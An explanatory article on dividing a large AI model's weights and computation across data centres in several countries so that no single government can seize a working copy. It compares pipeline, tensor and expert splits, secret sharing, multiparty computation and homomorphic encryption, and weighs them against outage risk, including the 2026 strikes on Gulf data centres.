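# Splitting an AI model's weights and compute across countries so that no single site can run it

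## What it means to divide a running AI model between countries

Splitting an AI model across countries is a proposed way for several governments to share control of it. Data centres in different countries each hold some of the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and must work together whenever somebody uses the model. A government that takes over the data centre on its own soil therefore gets only part of the model and can't run it alone. Researchers at DeepMind proposed the core technique in 2018, a company called Pluralis Research has since developed it commercially, and a January 2026 policy note added a version of it to a plan for an international AI project.

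Governments can sign a treaty that gives each of them a vote on how to use an AI system, but whoever governs the territory where the machines are can send in the police or the army to seize them. A forum post, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, concedes that the access restrictions of the international body it proposes would become irrelevant if a member state defected and kept the hardware on its territory. For that case, the post falls back on remote off-switches and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Splitting the model so that no single site can run it is meant to leave a government with little to gain from seizing the machines on its territory.

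Seizure here means that a government takes control of a site on its territory against the wishes of the other parties. It differs from theft over a network, where an intruder has to get in unnoticed and copy the data out before anyone closes the connection. A state that seizes a site has the building, chips and disks, may have months to examine the hardware, and can pressure the engineers who used to run it. How much the state gains depends mostly on what the disks hold, which depends on what an AI model physically is.

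### Weights, layers and activations

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its main part is a neural network, a long series of layers that each do arithmetic on lists of numbers and pass the results to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes each layer as a set of connected nodes and a weight as the strength of one connection. During training, software feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights after each mistake. People don't write the weights by hand and can't work them out from the network's design alone. Most writers use "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably, although USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, also counts biases and other trainable values as parameters.

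Inference means running a trained model to get output. The model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but during inference it computes new activations for every token it handles. Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

A model's weights stay fixed, so they can be stored in a file, which can be easy to carry. For example, Moonshot, the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3, put the model's weights online for anyone to download on 27 July 2026 (date from Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). The *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. Running the model also requires a program that specifies how the layers connect and enough graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) to hold the weights in fast memory.

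Producing the weights is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one is cheap by comparison. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at the think tank RAND, put the computing cost for a language model at usually less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said a thief might also need some machine-learning skill and the exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal, but he considered these small obstacles compared with producing the weights. A state that seized the machines would probably find the architecture anyway, since the program that runs the model is stored on them. It would also avoid any monitoring the developer applied to its customers. For these reasons, a 2024 RAND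 report on protecting weights calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation.

A government that seizes an ordinary AI data centre gets everything it needs to run the model: the file of weights, the program that uses them, and the chips. The proposal is to split the weights between countries so that no single site has the whole file.

### A model on two sites

Two countries could divide an 80-layer model by hosting layers 1 to 40 in country A and layers 41 to 80 in country B. Engineers call each block of consecutive layers a pipeline stage. They already divide models this way within a single data centre, because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Dividing a model between countries makes the connection between stages longer.

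Suppose a user sends a question to site A. The software there cuts the text into tokens, uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, and runs the lists through layers 1 to 40. Site A then sends the activations from layer 40 across the border. Site B runs them through layers 41 to 80 and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token and sends it back to site A, which needs it to start on the next one. This loop repeats for every token of the answer.

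Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, a paper that Pluralis first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, write a model of this kind as a chain of functions. With two stages it is:

X₁ = f₁(X₀; θ₁)
X₂ = f₂(X₁; θ₂)

Here X₀ is the input, θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights at sites A and B, and X₁ is the set of activations at the border. Each site can do its part of the computation without access to the other's weights. Only X₁ and the chosen token have to be sent between the sites.

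The two sites exchange far less data than they store. If the example model has the overall size and width of Kimi K3, its layers pass on 7,168 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, A sends B about 14 kilobytes per token, and B sends back only a few bytes. For a question of 1,000 tokens, A sends roughly 14 megabytes in one batch. An answer of 500 tokens adds about 7 megabytes, spread over some 500 round trips. The roughly 1.4 trillion parameters at each site never move, and they amount to around a hundred million times as much data as one token's activations.

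| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Layers 1 to 40 and the table that turns tokens into numbers | Layers 41 to 80 and the step that picks the next token |
| Receives, per new token | The token that site B has just picked | 7,168 activations from layer 40 |
| Sends, per new token | 7,168 activations, about 14 kilobytes | One token, a few bytes |
| Use to a seizing state on its own | Turns text into activations that nothing on the site can read | Can read such activations, but nothing on the site produces them |

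Half of a model split this way is far less useful than a model half as good as the original. Training fits layer 41 to the particular activations that layer 40 produces, and no other network produces quite the same ones. A state that seizes site B, which holds the layers from 41 onward, and feeds it text, random numbers or another model's activations will get nonsense.

Each site also has a veto. If the operators in country B switch off their machines or refuse to process the data they receive, country A can't run the model either. The method's inventors wanted this veto more than they wanted protection against soldiers.

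### Where the idea comes from

Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind asked in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018) whether two or more parties could train a model together so that every pass through it, in training or in use, requires each party's consent. They were concerned about theft as well as governance, reasoning that a model trained over months or years accumulates value and becomes more tempting to steal.

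Two cryptographic methods for sharing control of a model already existed. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate jointly on numbers that none of them can see. Both were far too slow for training large networks. According to figures cited by Martic and colleagues, homomorphic encryption multiplied the computation more than a thousandfold, while secure multiparty computation multiplied it more than 24-fold and also required heavy communication. They proposed a much cruder method that needs much less computation, in which each party holds a separate, unencrypted subset of the parameters.

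In their illustration, Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. In each training step, Alice runs her layer and sends the activations to Bob. Bob finishes the calculation, measures the error and works backwards through his layers. He then sends Alice the gradients, which she uses to calculate the adjustments to her weights. Neither needs the other's weights, so a model trained this way can be split between them from the start of training.

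A plain split takes less computation than encryption but gives a weaker guarantee. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that experts have failed to crack, while a plain split relies on how much training it would take to replace the missing piece. Martic and colleagues had to measure that amount by experiment, and they warned that faster methods than the ones they tried probably exist. They also noted that an attacker might have kept earlier activations or might be able to insert its own training data. They concluded only that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive, and they did not discuss governments.

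Pluralis Research arrived at the same property by asking how to fund training. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a network of strangers who train a large model over the internet and receive part-ownership in proportion to the computing power they contribute, in the form of credentials that let the holder use the model or sell access to it. The scheme fails if anyone can obtain the full weights, because one well-run data centre could then serve the model more cheaply than the scattered network, making the credentials worthless. Long therefore requires that no participant or group of participants be able to extract a usable model with less computing power than training it from scratch would take. This requirement is stricter than any in the DeepMind paper.

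Pluralis has built some of this, and reports training an 8.6-billion-parameter model, in shards, on 500 billion tokens across 330 contributors' machines. This is good evidence that a model about 300 times smaller than Kimi K3 can be trained in pieces over ordinary internet connections. It is weaker evidence that the approach would work for governments, which face a different threat. Long and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a small fraction of the machines and keeps rejoining under new names to collect one stage after another. Their technique counters this by altering the weights at intervals so that pieces from different moments do not fit together. If a handful of states ran the model at large, known sites, an attacker could seize a building without using false names, and one building may hold a large part of the model.

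The version that concerns governments comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The philosopher William MacAskill sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026). By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He bases the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran an early global satellite network. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds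 of the founders.

Voting rights offer little protection if one member can seize the machines, and MacAskill adds two physical safeguards. First, the project would spread its data centres across the founding countries, with half of the computing power in the US, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Second, "if technically feasible", the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. MacAskill suggests doing this with secret sharing, a cryptographic method for dividing a secret into parts. The encryption is meant to guard against defection by the US, for example if it took full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI. He treats theft of the weights by non-members as a separate problem, to be handled by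 strong information security in general.

The proposal is too tentative and brief to rely on heavily as a design. MacAskill presents the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he expects to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". In a footnote, he says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. The note covers dividing the weights in only a few lines, and the draft treaty in its appendix has no clause on it, though it does specify where the computing power goes.

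The note's scheme also protects less than the two-site example, because encrypting the parts secures the weights only in storage. Once six members have agreed to decrypt them and the model is running, some machines hold the weights in usable form, and the note doesn't specify whether those machines are in one country or several. If they are all in the US, the safeguard lapses at about the time it was meant to apply. A model that runs in pieces in different countries would close this gap, which is the reason to combine the DeepMind method with Forethought's political proposal.

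Other plans for international AI projects keep the weights whole. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would confine all advanced AI research to a single, highly secure facility, so only the host government could seize everything. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers sending the complete weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country if security is good enough. No member would then depend on another to use the model, but each could also run it without the others' consent.

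### The five premises

The claim for splitting is only that a government that seizes one site does not get a working copy of the model. The government does get the chips, which it can use to run another model, and it can usually stop the shared model for everyone. Even this limited claim holds only if five conditions are all met.

1. No site holds every part. If one site does, seizing that site is seizing the model, and the other sites are decoration. The likeliest way for this to go wrong is gradual. Operators like spare copies, because a machine failure at one stage stops the whole chain, and Long and colleagues' own design keeps several replicas of each stage. A site that starts storing its neighbours' layers as a precaution may end up with the full set.

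2. No full copy exists anywhere else. Unless the partners train the model in pieces, as Alice and Bob do, the developer will have had a complete file before anyone divided it, and probably backups and test copies too. A seizing state that can reach one of these has no need of the other sites. If the copy lies abroad the seizing state may be out of luck, but then some other government has a whole model within its grasp, and the partners have only changed which of them they must trust. For Kimi K3 the premise is plainly false. Anyone can download it, so dividing it would protect nothing.

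3. The missing part cannot be rebuilt in time. A state with layers 41 to 80 can attach fresh, untrained layers in front of them and train until the whole works again, perhaps on the very chips it has seized. In many of their tests on small image-recognition and game-playing networks, Martic and colleagues needed about 40% of the original training cost to get back to full performance, and often much less for partial performance. How long is long enough depends on what the other governments would do with the delay, whether that is cutting off the supply of chips or training a better model. If rebuilding takes a week, the split has bought a week.

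4. The divided model is still useful. Every token of an answer has to cross the border and come back, and a model that keeps its users waiting will lose them. Belfield points to the efficiency and speed to be had from running complete copies in several countries, which is a reason for partners to want whole copies of their own. The danger is less that they would give up on the model than that they would quietly put it back together in one place for everyday work, at which point the first premise is gone as well.

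5. The sites answer to different governments. Borders on a map do not guarantee this. If one company operates both sites, a court or ministry in its home country may be able to order it to bring the pieces together, and no soldier need go near the other data centre. Close allies may also act as one. Five of Forethought's nine founders are the Five Eyes countries, which MacAskill chose partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Under his two-thirds rule they would need one more member to decrypt the weights. If this premise fails, a single government can assemble the model however well the engineers have divided it.

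## Ways of dividing a model, and what each piece reveals

Cutting a model between two layers, such as 40 and 41, gives each country a shard, a piece made of ordinary weights that a state can read, copy and train if it seizes them. Cryptographers have another way of dividing data, which gives each site a share. A share is a file of random-looking numbers that reveals nothing about the weights until someone combines enough shares. A state that seizes a shard has part of an expensive product and can try to rebuild the rest, while a state that seizes a share has nothing to start from, however many chips it controls. The drawback of shares is that running a model on them is very slow.

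### Secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Using padlocks would take 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, so Shamir uses a polynomial instead.

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To share a secret number D among n sites so that any k of them can recover it, a dealer picks a prime number p larger than both D and n, draws the other coefficients at random, and forms:

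q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

"Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Site 1 receives q(1), site 2 receives q(2), and so on. The secret is q(0), which the dealer gives to nobody.

Suppose the secret is a single weight, stored as the whole number 7, and any two of three sites should be able to recover it. The dealer picks p = 11 and draws a₁ = 4, so q(x) = 7 + 4x. Site 1's share is 11 mod 11 = 0, site 2's is 15 mod 11 = 4, and site 3's is 19 mod 11 = 8. Sites 1 and 3 can recover the weight by pooling their shares. The line through them rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so its value at x = 0 is 0 − 4 = −4, which equals 7 mod 11.

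Site 2's share alone shows only that the line has the value 4 at x = 2. A secret of 0 fits this with a slope of 2, a secret of 1 fits it with a slope of 7, and every other candidate up to 10 also has exactly one slope that fits. The dealer drew the slope at random, so all eleven candidates are equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret.

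Each share is as large as the secret. Under a six-of-nine rule, sharing 2.8 terabytes of weights would give each of nine governments a 2.8-terabyte file, about 25 terabytes in all. It is much more efficient to encrypt the weights once and share only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long. Shamir, who had keys in mind when he designed the scheme, also pointed out that the dealer can issue new shares of the same secret at any time by drawing a new polynomial. A spy who collects one share before the change and another after it can't combine them.

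The weakness is that the secret must be rebuilt before anyone can use it. In Shamir's example, a company requires three executives to sign a cheque. Each inserts a card into a signing device, which rebuilds the company's secret key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device has the whole key only for a moment, but a language model needs its weights for every token, so the site that runs it has all of them in memory for as long as the service is up. MacAskill's note for Forethought names "Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method" in a footnote, so his proposal protects a model only in storage.

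### Pipeline stages

A pipeline split, like the two-site example, runs each block of layers where it is stored, so the model doesn't have to be reassembled. With more than two sites, activations cross every boundary between stages for each new token. Each site also keeps a key-value cache of the intermediate results that its own layers will reuse for later tokens. Without the cache, the sites would have to send the whole conversation through the pipeline again for every new token.

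Anyone who seizes a stage gets complete, working layers. The main uncertainty about this method is how much it costs to train replacements for the missing layers.

The sites running the stages can also learn something about what users are doing. Site B in the two-site example picks the tokens, so it can read every answer. It receives the questions only as activations, but these do little to hide them. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems, mentions recent attacks that reconstruct a user's input from a split model's activations. A government that joins such a project should assume that its partners can read its prompts.

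A model can also be split so that one site holds both ends and another holds the middle. To protect the user from the cloud provider, Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built a system that converts text to numbers and back on the user's own GPU and sends the activations over a wide-area network to a cloud GPU, which runs the layers in between. If two countries split a model this way, the country with the ends would see all the text, and the country with the middle would see only activations.

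### Tensor splits

A tensor split cuts through every layer instead of between layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying a matrix of weights W by a list of activations x. If the engineers cut W into a left half and a right half, and x into a top half and a bottom half, then:

Wx = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂

Site A computes W₁x₁, site B computes W₂x₂, and they add the results. They can't wait until the end of the model to add, because the next step is usually nonlinear, so applying it to each result separately and then adding gives a different answer from adding first.

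The language models discussed here are transformers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Engineers can arrange a tensor split so that a standard layer needs only two exchanges, one after each part. An 80-layer model still needs 160 exchanges per token, whereas a two-stage pipeline needs one crossing and one returned token. The exchanges total about 2.3 megabytes in each direction, which a good connection can carry easily. The number of exchanges is the bigger problem, because the sites have to wait for each one before continuing. Engineers therefore normally use tensor splits between chips a few metres apart.

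Someone who seizes a site gets a slice of every layer, such as half of the attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) and half of the feed-forward neurons. Martic and colleagues expected a model with gaps in every layer to be easy to restore, citing dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But they didn't test this kind of gap, and developers have trained many large language models without dropout.

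A seized half of a tensor-split model would probably work badly before retraining. *Comet* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a small predictor to skip the parts of Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, that would contribute little to the next token. Skipping 89.1% of the parts gave 86.4% accuracy on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Skipping 94.8%, which removed about half of what was left, cut accuracy to 64.3%. The predictor dropped the parts it scored lowest, whereas a tensor split removes half of the parts regardless of how useful they are. The seized half is therefore not a ready-made smaller model, but it contains some of every layer, so it gives a state willing to retrain it a better starting point than a block of layers without the ones before it.

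### Splitting by experts

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. If S is the set the router picks, the output is:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in S

Eᵢ is the i-th expert and gᵢ is the importance that the router assigns to it. Each token uses only a minority of the weights. In one model that Das and colleagues list, about 2.8 billion of 16.4 billion parameters are active for each token. The experts usually contain most of the parameters, so dividing the experts between sites divides most of the model.

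Suppose each layer has 256 experts, split evenly between two sites, and the router picks eight for each token. If the choices are spread evenly, the chance that all eight are at the site already working on the token is less than 0.5%. Almost every layer then has to send activations across the border and wait for the results, so an 80-layer model needs about 80 round trips per token. Training the router to prefer nearby experts would reduce this traffic, but it would also give each country a set of experts that work well together, which would make a seized site more useful.

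If every site keeps its own copy of the attention parts and the router, a state that seizes a site can restrict the router to the experts it has. The model will then produce text without any retraining, and the quality may be high. Researchers at the chip company Cerebras reported in 2025 that they could delete half of the experts from very large models, including an earlier model in the Kimi series, with almost no loss on coding tasks. They measured how much each expert contributed and deleted the least useful, whereas a seizing state can't choose which experts it gets. Even so, a site with half of the experts and all the non-expert parts may have most of the model's ability in some areas, and storing more experts at each site increases this risk.

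A safer arrangement would put all the attention parts and the router in one country and all the experts in another. Neither country could then get sensible text from its piece alone, but data would still have to make a round trip between them in every layer. A pipeline split gives the same protection with far fewer crossings.

### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation lets sites run a model together without combining its weights. Each site holds a share of the weights, receives a share of the user's input, and produces a share of the answer. Only the user combines the shares of the answer.

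The simplest version for two sites is additive sharing. To share a weight w, a dealer gives site A a random number w₁ and gives site B w₂ = w − w₁, again keeping only remainders. Each number looks random on its own, and the two add up to w.

A linear layer multiplies activations by weights and adds up the products. The additions are easy. If the sites have shares of two numbers u and v, site A computes u₁ + v₁ and site B computes u₂ + v₂. These are valid shares of u + v, and the sites haven't sent each other anything. Multiplying a shared weight by a shared activation is harder:

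wx = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂

Site A can compute w₁x₁ and site B can compute w₂x₂. The other two terms, w₁x₂ and w₂x₁, each combine a number at site A with a number at site B, and a site that sent its number openly would reveal its share.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which Yan and colleagues use in Comet. Before the computation starts, a dealer picks random numbers a and b, calculates c = ab, and gives each site shares of all three. The sites then reveal to each other d = w − a and e = x − b. These disclose nothing about w and x, because a and b are random and the sites don't reuse them for other numbers. The product is now:

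wx = c + db + ea + de

Both sites know d and e, so each can compute its share of c + db + ea without the other, and one of them adds de to its share. The table below shows an example in arithmetic mod 11.

| | True value | Site A's share | Site B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation x | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Random a | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Random b | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| c = ab | 1 | 4 | 8 |
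| d = w − a, revealed to both | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| e = x − b, revealed to both | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Product wx | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Site A computes 4 + 5×1 + 10×8 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 11. Site B computes 8 + 5×5 + 10×5 + 5×10 = 133, which also leaves 1. The shares add up to 2, which is the remainder when 7 × 5 = 35 is divided by 11.

When multiplying whole matrices, the sites can mask each weight and each activation once instead of once per multiplication, which saves much traffic. The nonlinear steps are still awkward because they involve comparisons, exponentials and square roots, which the sites have to build from many small operations with messages in between.

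A government that controls both the dealer and one site can read the weights, because the dealer knows a, each site sees d, and w = d + a. Yan and colleagues assume a trustworthy dealer, but they note that the sites can instead generate the triples themselves by cryptographic methods.

Much of the research aims to hide a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model, rather than to protect the model from seizure, and the company often keeps its weights in plain form. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026), the user contributes the prompt and the provider contributes the weights, so a state that seized the provider's data centre would get the complete model. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. Comet is closer to what governments would need, because its servers have only shares of both the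 weights and the input.

This also affects the overhead. Das and colleagues observe that multiplying by weights adds relatively little overhead under these methods, and that nonlinear steps usually account for most of it, but that the multiplications add more when the weights are secret. Yan and colleagues found that linear layers produced 60% of the traffic for OPT-6.7B, a model similar in size to Llama2-7B. Speed records for systems with known weights may therefore overstate how fast the method runs when the weights are secret.

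### What computing on shares costs now

Besides the increase in computation, each multiplication of two 16-bit numbers requires more than 16 bytes of communication, according to a figure Martic and colleagues cited in 2018. At that rate, Llama2-7B, which needs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, would generate more than 100 gigabytes of traffic per token. Researchers have since reduced this traffic considerably and can now run models with billions of parameters, but still far too slowly for a chatbot.

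| System | Model and task | Who has the weights | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Llama2-7B, 512-token prompt, 16-token answer | Servers, as shares | 24 minutes | 659 GB exchanged |
| PUMA, figures from Das and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, one further token | Three servers, as shares | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB exchanged |
| CrypTen, figures from Zhao and Fang | Llama2-7B, one pass over 64 tokens | Provider, in plain form | 170 seconds | Not given |
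| FuseFSS | LLaMA-7B, one pass over 64 tokens | Public by default | 8.9 seconds | 134 GB of single-use keys |

Over a 5-gigabit-per-second connection, Comet took 7 minutes to produce the first token and about 70 seconds for each later one. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take nearly ten hours. At 100 megabits per second, the first token alone took more than three hours. PUMA sends less data per token but isn't clearly faster. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts it at about 5 minutes per token, and the shorter time from Das and colleagues doesn't include reading the prompt.

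FuseFSS appears much faster, but its time excludes generating and delivering the keys. The two servers use up 134 gigabytes of keys in a single pass, and every pass needs new ones. The time also comes from two GPUs without a long-distance link between them. For a much smaller model, BERT-base, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds and projected 9.9 seconds over a network with a 4-millisecond round trip, which is short for a connection between countries.

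All of these models are far smaller than the largest ones. Das and colleagues found that the record for conventional cryptographic methods had stood at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while ordinary models had passed a trillion. They used the published measurements to project what bigger models would need. PUMA would need about 27 minutes and 21 gigabytes per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, and about 2.6 hours and 119 gigabytes per token for one with 405 billion. SIGMA is the fastest type of system in their comparison and the one that FuseFSS improves on. It would need about 115 seconds per token at 70 billion parameters, plus 1.4 terabytes of single-use keys. An ordinary GPU server produces a token from a model that size in tens of milliseconds.

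These comparisons are rough because the systems differ in hardware, networks and assumptions about trust. Das and colleagues judged only one of 1,891 possible pairs to be directly comparable. This hardly matters, though, because the overall gap is so large. They estimate that the cryptographic methods need between a thousand and a hundred thousand times the resources of ordinary inference. Recent improvements are small by comparison. Comet was about 2.7 times as fast as PUMA on the 16-token task, and FuseFSS was at most 1.22 times as fast as SIGMA on LLaMA-7B.

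An international project might also want more than two or three participants. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested small networks and found that going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, excluding communication time. Larger groups are possible, though. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes neural networks running on a variant of Shamir's shares among 11 to 63 parties, over a simulated network with a 40-millisecond round trip.

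Computing on Shamir's shares limits the voting rule. Members can still add two shared numbers locally, because the sum of two polynomials of degree k − 1 has the same degree. Multiplying the numbers gives a polynomial of degree 2k − 2, which takes 2k − 1 shares to determine. A six-of-nine rule would therefore require eleven shares, but there are only nine members. The project would have to lower the threshold to five or use Beaver triples, which work with any threshold.

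Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 also assume that every party follows the protocol, though some may try to learn what they can from the messages they see. This assumption matters less in an open seizure, because the other governments would notice and stop taking part. A state that secretly altered its software while still cooperating would be more dangerous, and protecting against that slows the computation further.

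### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, a single site can run the whole model on encrypted weights and produce an encrypted answer, without being able to read either. Martic and colleagues point out that the decryption key can be split among several parties, who then keep control over how the model is used. Each party should apply its share of the key to the answer separately. If they rebuilt the key in one place, whoever controlled that place could also decrypt the weights.

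Homomorphic encryption needs no exchanges during the computation, so distance between countries barely affects it, but it requires a huge amount of computation. Das and colleagues report that NEXUS, a system running on four A100 GPUs, takes 52 seconds per token when it handles 32 queries together. A single query takes about 28 minutes per token, and they project 4 hours at 70 billion parameters and 23 hours at 405 billion. These figures may be too low for governments, because such systems usually encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable to the site, and encrypting both makes each multiplication take more computation.

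Some systems use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and multiparty computation for the rest. One of them, BumbleBee, took 832 seconds and exchanged 5.6 gigabytes of data per token for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It took about five times as long as PUMA and exchanged more data, although it ran on ordinary processors and needs only two parties instead of PUMA's three.

### The trade-off between secrecy and speed

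The table below compares the methods for splitting an 80-layer model as wide as Kimi K3 between two sites, except where it gives a different size.

| Method | What one seized site reveals | Runs while divided? | What crosses the border per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's secret sharing, storage only | Nothing from a share; everything at the site that runs the model | No | Nothing once one site has the whole model |
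| Pipeline stages | Complete layers, useless alone | Yes | About 14 kilobytes and one returned token |
| Tensor split | A slice of every layer, probably poor without retraining | Yes | About 2.3 megabytes each way, in 160 exchanges |
| Expert split | Some of the experts, and possibly a working model if the site has the other parts | Yes | Activations and results, in about 80 round trips |
| Secure multiparty computation | Nothing, if the site has only shares and the dealer is honest | Yes | Gigabytes, even at 7 billion parameters |
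| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing, if the weights are encrypted and the key is elsewhere | Yes, though one site does all the computing | Only the encrypted input and answer |

No method in the table runs the model quickly while keeping its weights hidden. Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption hide the weights while the model runs, but they take minutes or hours per token. Shamir's scheme adds almost no overhead, but someone has to reassemble the model before running it. Only the pipeline, tensor and expert splits could serve a very large model today, and each gives every site some of the model's actual weights.

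Pipeline stages are the best of these for sites in different countries. They need the fewest crossings, and a state that seizes one can't use it until it replaces the missing layers. The partners can also add secret sharing. Each site would encrypt its layers on disk, and the governments would split the keys among themselves using Shamir's scheme. A state that seized a site while it was switched off, or accidentally cut the power while seizing it, would find only encrypted files. If the machines were still running, it could try to copy the layers from their memory.

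## How many sites must take part: thresholds, outages and the power to stop the model

In a plain pipeline split, every government that runs a stage has a veto over the use of the model. The partners may want that veto, but an accident such as a burst water pipe at any one site would also stop the model. They could adopt a threshold, a rule under which any k of the n sites can run the model and any smaller group can't. This makes the service far more reliable, but if the sites hold plain weights, a group just below the threshold can hold nearly all of the model.

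### Outages when every site is needed

Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services or AWS, uses the term "hard dependency" for a component whose interruption directly interrupts the system that relies on it. Each stage of a pipeline is a hard dependency. The availability of a system is the fraction of the time that it works, and AWS's *Availability with dependencies* gives its theoretical maximum as the product of the availabilities of everything it depends on. If n sites each work a fraction a of the time and fail independently, the availability of the model is:

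A = aⁿ

A site that works 99% of the time is down for 3.65 days a year. A model that needs two such sites works 98% of the time, and one that needs nine works 91.4% of the time, so it is down for about 32 days a year. For the nine-site model to work 99% of the time, each site would have to work about 99.89% of the time, which is less than ten hours of downtime a year. The connections between sites must also work, so the real figures would be somewhat worse.

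With a threshold, the model works whenever at least k sites do:

A = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i sites from n. The table compares the two rules for sites that each work 99% of the time.

| Sites | Downtime per year if all are needed | Threshold | Downtime per year with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.8 days | 2 of 3 | 2.6 hours |
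| 5 | 17.9 days | 3 of 5 | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 31.6 days | 6 of 9 | 38 seconds |

Governments may also withdraw on purpose. If each of nine governments had a 5% chance per year of switching off its site over a dispute, and the disputes were unrelated, a model that needed all nine sites would have a 37% chance of being stopped at least once in a given year.

### The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf

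These calculations assume that sites fail independently, which is a poor assumption in a war. In early March 2026, Iran retaliated for a joint US-Israeli military campaign with drone strikes, including on Gulf states that host American bases. According to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near an AWS facility in Bahrain damaged infrastructure there. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the strike in the Emirates was the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre.

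The damage grew over the following months, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight fires did further harm. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres that it keeps apart so that one accident doesn't disable them all. In April, the disruption of a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed even its multi-zone services to withstand.

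Two zones that each fail independently 1% of the time would be down together for about 53 minutes a year. In Bahrain, the same war disabled two zones, and the region was still out of service five months later. The strikes also hit two countries within days of each other, because both host American forces. All nine founders in Forethought's plan are the US or its close partners, so an enemy at war with one of them might well attack several. The table's 38 seconds is therefore a reasonable estimate only for unrelated accidents.

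Permanent data loss is a bigger problem for a divided model than the outage. If each stage existed at only one site, destroying that site would destroy part of the model. The other partners would then have to train a replacement, as a state that seized a site would. Most AWS customers in the two regions had already moved elsewhere, using backups if they had them. Each stage needs a backup too, but an unencrypted copy in another country would give that country's government a second stage. An encrypted copy abroad is much safer if the key stays at home, and the key is small enough to store in several places there.

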